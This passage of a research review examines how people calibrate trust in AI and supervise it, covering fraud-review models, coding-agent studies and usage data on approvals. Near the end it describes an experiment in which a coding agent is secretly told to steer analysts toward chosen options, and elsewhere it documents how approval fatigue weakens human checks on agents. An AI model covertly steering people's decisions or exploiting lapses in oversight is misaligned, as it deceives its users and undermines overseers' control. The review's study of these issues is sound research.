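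Checking all 100 payments takes more than eight hours, so the analyst is unlikely to stay alert throughout. The next table shows the results if fatigue halves the catch rate to 40%.

| When fatigue sets in | Errors left, 30 checked | Errors left, all checked | Checking all pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.4 | 2 | 146 minutes |
| Before the first check | 7.2 | 6 | 292 minutes |
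| After the 30 least certain | 4.4 | 3.2 | 292 minutes |
| Only for analysts who must check all 100, from the start | 4.4 | 6 | Never |

In the last row, analysts who face a full day of checking skim from the start, so checking everything takes more than three times as long and leaves more errors. Requiring a person to review every case could have this effect.

An 80% catch rate may also be optimistic for AI agents on long tasks. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked an agent's work using a detailed log of its steps missed small errors with large consequences.

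An organisation can test how much its conclusions depend on such assumptions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) did this in a simulation of reviewing US food benefit payments. It compared choosing what to review by risk alone with using both risk and AI flags. Where both methods met the target, using risk alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much if each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if it took 10. Raising the success rate of ordinary checks from 50% to 90% cut the ratio to 2.5.

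### What misplaced trust costs

The analyst's trust affects these results by influencing how long they decide to check. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time to find one. If a 5-minute check catches 80% of errors, *κ* is about 3.1 minutes.

Suppose a missed error takes up 310 more minutes than one that is found and fixed. Checking is worthwhile only while the chance of an error is above *κ*/310, or 1%. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, the best check lasts about 7 minutes. If it is wrong in 5%, the best check lasts 5 minutes. Either way, 1% of cases end up with an undetected error, so the better model makes the work faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the model's error rate drops below 1% and checking stops being worthwhile.

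The next table shows what happens if the model is wrong in 10% of cases but the analyst believes something else.

| Error rate the analyst believes | Minutes per check | Errors that slip through | Total loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (over-trust) | 2.2 | 5% | 7.4 minutes |
| 10% (calibrated) | 7.2 | 1% | 0 |
| 50% (under-trust) | 12.2 | 0.2% | 2.5 minutes |

The over-trusting analyst saves 5 minutes per case but loses more than twice that through extra errors. A manager who measured only speed would rate this analyst above the calibrated one. Under-trust by the same factor causes a third as much loss, so too little trust is safer than too much when missed errors have serious consequences.

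These results depend on the assumed shape of the search, but the model predicts that over-trust makes work faster and worse whatever that shape is. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer checking AI-written company briefs. When told that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. No one has yet run a similar experiment with people.

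### More code, but few more releases

Software development shows how a large gain at one step can shrink by the end of a workflow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

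| Output | After adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any marketplace. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to release.

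Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may reflect projects they were about to start anyway. Counting releases also treats large and small ones alike, so the 30% could understate what each release contains. Even so, a company that measured only commits would have greatly overestimated the effect on finished software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a bottleneck at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

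| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The company met its target, but the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, because total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company's measure of success did not include the loss of human review.

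It is unclear whether the loss did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages, and poorly understood code may cause trouble only years later. The company has saved time if the AI reviewers catch as much as people did, but otherwise it has only put off the work of dealing with what they missed.

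Some developers now use AI to decide what to focus on. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% had used it to prioritise among the changes in a pull request and 13% to prioritise among pull requests. This is like checking the 30 least certain payments, and it works only if the AI ranks the errors near the top.

### What to measure

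An evaluation needs several measures because each can improve while another gets worse.

| Measure | For a fraud team | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | Money lost to fraud and honest payments blocked | The work it took |
| Time | Staff minutes from alert to final result, including rework and customer calls | Errors nobody has found |
| Checking | Share of payments checked, and share of known errors that checks catch | Whether the checks were worth the time |
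| Recovery from errors | Time until someone finds and corrects a wrong decision, and the damage by then | Errors nobody ever finds |
| Lasting skill | Accuracy on past cases without the model | How people do with the model |

Measures of reliance on single cases can explain why an outcome changed, but they are not outcomes. The trusting analyst, for example, over-relied more but finished with more right answers. Similarly, if fraud losses fall while over-reliance rises, the bank should normally count that as an improvement.

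Evaluators can combine time and errors without first deciding how many minutes an error should count for. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If an AI saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error counts for less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. Managers who disagree about how much an error should count can at least see where their decision would change.

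An evaluation should consider recovery separately because two workflows with the same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage. A customer who reports a wrongly blocked payment within an hour only has to make a phone call, but if nobody notices the block for a week, the customer may lose the house they were buying.

The measurements should also begin before the system arrives. Browne, Bakker and colleagues argued in *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022) that clinicians start forming trust in an AI long before they see its interface, based on factors such as who built it and what data it was trained on. A bank that first surveys its analysts after the launch has no baseline for their trust or their results.

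### Trials, staged rollouts and logs

A randomised trial is the clearest way to establish cause and effect. To find out whether calibrating trust helps, a bank could randomly assign teams to work alone, with the model, or with the model and a trust-adaptiveintervention. It could also record what the model would have decided alone. The difference in outcomes between the two groups that use the model is the effect of the intervention. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning single payments, because an analyst who learns from a warning on one payment will behave differently on the next.

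An independent auditor should then examine a sample of finished cases from every group without knowing which group each case came from. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases contain an error, the auditor must check about 300 cases and find no errors.

Trials measure average effects well but reveal little about individual tasks. Lijo reanalysed a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools. The slowdown across the 246 tasks is 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the times. Programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

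If a bank plans to give the model to everyone, it can stage the rollout and choose at random which teams start first. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without the model. The order has to be random because enthusiasts differ from their colleagues. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers chose when to start using AI, and early adopters were already far more productive than others before they started. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own past, but their estimates of the average effect of adoption still ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method.

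Logs are easy to collect and cover every case, but they can make a change in who does the work look like a change in how people work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific users of AI, whose work gets little review, account for most of the gap.

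Logs also don't show errors in payments that nobody checked, so analysts should check the 30 least certain cases and a few of the other 70, chosen at random. Mixing in old cases with known errors would show how many errors the analysts catch and whether they catch fewer late in the day.

### Losing skill

People who let an AI do most of a task may gradually become worse at it. The fraud team would notice this when the model was unavailable, but it would matter sooner because analysts need the same skill to check the model's work. If their catch rate on the 30 least certain payments fell from 80% to 60%, the errors left would rise from 4.4 to 5.8, even though the model and the procedure had not changed.

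Junior staff may be most at risk, since they might never acquire the skill. Scientific American reports that junior developers who rely heavily on AI may find it harder to understand and finish the code they generated, or to write their own. More experienced colleagues then have to spend their own time helping them.

Few experiments could detect this. The typical study that Berger and colleagues examined was a single session of about 30 decisions. In their 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. They cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that generative AI without safeguards can harm learning in high school mathematics.

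A bank could test its analysts without the model's help before introducing the model and every few months afterwards, using past payments with known outcomes. Thirty payments would give only a rough score for each analyst, but 20 analysts would make 600 decisions, enough to detect a large decline in the team's accuracy. The bank would also need a comparison group that uses the model less, because new types of fraud could make the test harder for everyone.

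A decline would not always be a reason to stop using the model. Analysts may no longer need to recognise a simple stolen card if the model almost never misses one. But they need to keep the skills the workflow still depends on, such as judging cases where the model's confidence is low. The bank could preserve these skills by having analysts decide some of those cases before they see the model's answer, and telling them the outcome afterwards.

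## What happens to trust in real workplaces?

Most of the evidence on how trust changes comes from short experiments with little at stake. At work, people use the same system for months, hear about its failures from colleagues and may have to answer for its mistakes. Some researchers have interviewed or watched people at work, and a few have analysed logs of what they did. Companies also publish data on the customers and staff who use their AI products. These samples are very large, but the companies have an interest in the results.

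### Pilots and air traffic controllers

The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, Auto GCAS takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and colleagues studied F-16 pilots' trust in the system over several years. In their first-year results, published in 2017 and based on interviews, pilots generally trusted it but kept a healthy scepticism. Their trust grew because the system had saved lives, and they tended to blame its faults on hardware.

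Most pilots have little experience of their own with a system that acts only seconds before a crash, so they have to judge it largely by what happened to others. A model that updates trust after each interaction would have almost no interactions to learn from. TIP, which extends the Beta model to include teammates' opinions, comes closer to the pilots' situation.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) recently finished LOKI, a four-year project on AI for air traffic controllers and pilots. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* describes DLR's digital air traffic controller, DIRC, which carries out some tasks by itself and coordinates with a human controller over who does what. DLR tested teams of DIRC and a human controller in simulation and says they handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector of airspace.

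That result is a measurement of workload, not trust. A controller with 25% more aircraft to manage has less time to watch the digital controller. The teams could have reached the same figure because the human relied on the digital controller appropriately or because the human had stopped checking it.

LOKI also produced an assistant that suggests new routes or diversion airports to pilots in an emergency. Pilots wanted to know why it recommended an option and what its limits were, so they could check the advice against their own experience. Knowing what pilots want is useful to designers, but people's preferences don't reliably show what improves their decisions. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people performed best with the designs they liked least.

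### Hospitals

The hospital evidence comes mainly from interviews and from ethnography, in which researchers spend time with people at work. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) studied the early use of Apollo, a commercial AI system for brain MRI scans, in Danish hospital care for acute stroke. Their fieldwork ran from 2019 to 2024 and included about 60 hours of observation in meetings, training and clinical work. The hospital explored using Apollo to direct staff's attention during a scan and help decide which patients were most urgent, but not as an authority on the diagnosis.

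Whether staff trusted Apollo would therefore depend on what they used it for. A doctor could sensibly let it move a patient up the queue, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and still ignore its opinion when making the diagnosis. The research is suited to studying how an organisation fits a new tool into its routines, but sixty hours spread over several years is too little to follow how one doctor's trust changes from week to week.

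Doctors' trust in a tool may also depend on the people and institutions around it. *Beyond the algorithm*, a study of AI in radiology and oncology, argues that research on trustworthy AI has focused on technical conditions and neglected these relationships. It draws on sociological work in which patients' trust in a health system depends on their trust in its doctors, and vice versa.

Transparency could still help clinicians catch errors, even if they base their trust on something else. But if a radiologist relies on an AI because a respected colleague chose it, a few bad outputs may not change the radiologist's mind. The hospital may then need somebody to monitor the system and tell the staff when it gets worse.

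*From resistance to reliance*, which examines how radiologists' trust in AI varies, notes that routine use remains uneven despite rapid technical progress and a growing number of regulatory approvals.

### Security analysts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Like the fraud analysts, its members work through a stream of alerts under time pressure, and most alerts need a quick decision about whether to investigate.

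In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) simulated this work. Participants judged a sequence of alerts with an AI tool that suggested how serious each one was. Some alerts were clearly harmless or malicious, while others were borderline or misleading. The software logged each decision and how long it took, and participants periodically explained their reasoning aloud.

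Some people accepted the tool's advice more and more quickly, and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others kept checking and overruling the tool even after it had started to give good advice. Malamas and Koutras conclude that early errors can lock people into distrust, and a run of early successes into near-automatic acceptance.

Their design does not support that explanation. The tool behaved identically for every participant, showing the same alerts in the same order, so those who came to rely on it had met the same early errors as those who resisted it. The difference must lie in how they noticed or reacted to those errors. This is closer to Chung and Yang's finding that trust develops differently in people with similar experiences. To test whether early errors cause lasting distrust, researchers would have to randomize when the errors occur.

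Participants were also more likely to accept advice in assertive language than advice with hedges. An interface could therefore increase reliance without changing the AI's accuracy. The paper does not report how many people took part, and not all of them were professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras call for studies in working centres.

One such study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over 10 months of live work, an average of only about seven per analyst per month. Analysts turned to the model for help making sense of something or understanding its context, and seldom to decide whether a threat was real. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the research, says they preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions.

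Acceptance rates would miss most of this kind of reliance. An analyst might ask what an unfamiliar command does, get a wrong answer and then dismiss a real attack. The log would show the question and the analyst's own decision, but no advice to accept or reject. The model studied was a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old, and analysts may ask more of current ones. CSIRO plans to study two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts.

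There is less evidence about newer products, including those that vendors describe as autonomous. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined what security practitioners write about AI on Reddit, and noted how little research there is on real use. Such posts can reveal concerns that a vendor would not publicise, but people who post online may not be typical of the profession.

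### Experienced users of coding agents

Software development provides by far the most data. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a task. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default required the user's approval before each action. Users could turn on automatic approval instead, and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

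| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the news site The Decoder, instead emphasizes that experienced users intervene only slightly more often. Both readings fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but 91% of turns still passed without one.

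The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to give the agent freedom from the start. Tracking the same people over time would show how much each person changed.

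The rise in interruptions could occur without anyone becoming more watchful. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so has little reason to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If automatic approval covers 20% of turns, the overall rate is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%. If it covers 40%, the rate is 9%. These match the rates Anthropic observed, yet nobody's behaviour in the example changes within either mode. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would show whether people had become more watchful.

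Users interrupt AI agents for reasons other than to correct them. Anthropic used its AI model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%).

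### More trust, less attention or a different way of supervising?

An approval is a good check only if the person reads what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if 3% of requests were bad, someone who read every one and refused only the bad ones would also approve 97%.

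Anthropic tested attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Fatigue or habit is a more likely cause, unless the testers who reached 50 requests were simply the ones who clicked fastest.

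If manual approval catches so little, a user who turns it off late in a long session gives up a weak check. The user may have already stopped reading the requests, so fewer approvals would not mean less attention.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These figures are consistent with people supervising the direction of the work and leaving the steps to the agent.

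Anthropic inferred trust from behaviour, so it is harder to establish whether users trust the agent more. The longest 0.1% of the agent's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Growing trust could explain it, but so could more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product. If trust was the cause, users were not promptly adjusting their trust to each new model's abilities.

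There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff relied on the agent more as it performed better. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These averages come from a company whose employees know the product unusually well, and they do not show whether staff stopped intervening in the right cases.

Cost and convenience also affect how people use agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of the developers said they worked without an agent because doing the task themselves was sometimes faster or easier, and 51% did so to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits had no effect on their use. A price rise could therefore make people rely less on an agent even if they trust it as much as before.

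The volume of output also limits supervision. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimated in a study of its own workforce that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. Staff in that position can check only some of the output, regardless of how much they trust the agents.

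Selective checking is reasonable if people check the cases that most need it. Anthropic reports that, when outside developers built on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. It points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Even so, the gap gives some cause for concern, because people were less involved in the work where an error may be hardest to spot.

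The evidence suggests that users now supervise differently, paying close attention to plans and little to single commands, but it does not show how much trust contributed to this change. Later data will be even harder to interpret because in August 2026 Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. An automated check now reviews each action by default in those sessions, so a user who approves nothing may never have chosen to work that way.

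### Does expertise protect people?

Experts give coding agents more to do per instruction than novices do. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. The comparison adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work.

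Claude rated each person's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied twenty professionals with varying expertise, who thought aloud while they used the same agent to complete a data science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result.

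The two findings are compatible. An expert's precise instruction may let an agent do a lot of useful work, but the expert still has to examine that work. Work can also pass its tests and still be wrong in a way the tests do not cover.

Even experienced people may not notice how much an agent shapes their decisions. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random, but not to misrepresent the data.

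The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, and 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said the arguments came from an AI.

Both options were reasonable, so this was not over-reliance in the usual sense. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was also smaller. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. But the experiment weakens the claim that people keep control of planning. A log might record a decision as the analyst's when the agent had persuaded them to make it.

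### What companies advise designers

*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook*, advises designers of AI products to aim for the right level of trust rather than the highest, and to keep adjusting that level for as long as someone uses the product. This agrees with the research on trust calibration, although the chapter defines trust as a willingness to take a risk.

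The chapter recommends telling users when missing data means they should use their own judgement. In one example, a running app warns that its evening routes do not take street lighting into account. Naming a specific gap like this gives the user something to check. The pilots in the LOKI project also wanted to know their assistant's limits.

The advice on timing is less complete. Google recommends explaining in the moment, ideally in response to something the user has just done. Permission requests in Claude Code appear at the moment of decision, yet the testers let through about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Well-timed messages lose their effect when there are too many of them. Google's advice to explain more when the stakes are higher fits the coding data better, since users push back on plans far more often than on single actions.

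One of the chapter's recommendations, "Automate more when trust is high, or risk of error is low," could do harm because the "or" makes high trust sufficient. If a user trusted a poor system too much, the product would automate more of their work, and they would be unlikely to check the results. Requiring a low risk of error as well would avoid this.

The chapter also suggests that a new product "jump-start" people's trust by using sources they already trust. The running app, for example, might first show routes from the local parks department. The user can't judge from those routes how good the AI's later suggestions will be.

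Google's advice mainly concerns one person using one product. It offers little help to a hospital that must decide who monitors an AI system, or to a software company whose staff cannot read everything their AI agents write. Managers would still have to make these decisions even if the explanations on the screen were better.

Suppliers make stronger claims about their own installations. In its *Trustworthy AI series, part two*, the Smith Institute, a British company, describes forecasting models it built for the operator of Britain's electricity system. Each recommendation comes with an explanation of how the model reached it and how uncertain the recommendation is. The company says this changed how operators use the tools, because they can now explore the forecasts while still making the final decision. It gives no before-and-after measurements of trust, reliance or results, so the article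 shows what the designers intended but not how well the approach worked.

### Models of trust at work

None of these workplace studies tested a model that predicts trust from one interaction to the next. Researchers developed and tested the Beta model, OPTIMo and Li and colleagues' hidden-state model in simulations or online tasks. Wischnewski and colleagues' review found the same lack of field studies in research on trust calibration.

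| Evidence | Setting | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Lyons and colleagues | Live work | Pilots' accounts of their trust |
| DLR's LOKI project | Simulation | Traffic handled; what pilots wanted to know |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Live work | Meetings, training and clinical work |
| Malamas and Koutras | Simulation | Decisions, response times and spoken reasons |
| Singh and colleagues | Live work | Questions to a language model |
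| Anthropic, usage data | Live work | Approvals, interruptions and length of turns |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Test environment | Response to one dangerous command |

To test such a model properly, researchers would need repeated ratings of each person's trust and a record of when the system was right. The interviews give people's opinions without a record of each interaction, and the interaction logs don't include opinions.

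Coding agents come closest to what OPTIMo needs, because a user interrupting an agent resembles a supervisor taking over from a drone. But at least 36% of interruptions had causes such as a slow agent or a change of plan, so a model that treated every interruption as evidence of lost trust would often be wrong. OPTIMo can account for outside reasons for taking over, but someone has to identify them, and Anthropic relied on an AI to do so.

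Access to the data is also a problem, because most of it belongs to the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic has let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and kept only limited rights to review what they wrote. Outside researchers could use a similar arrangement to test a trust model on real work, but the company would also have to ask some of its users how much they trusted the agent.
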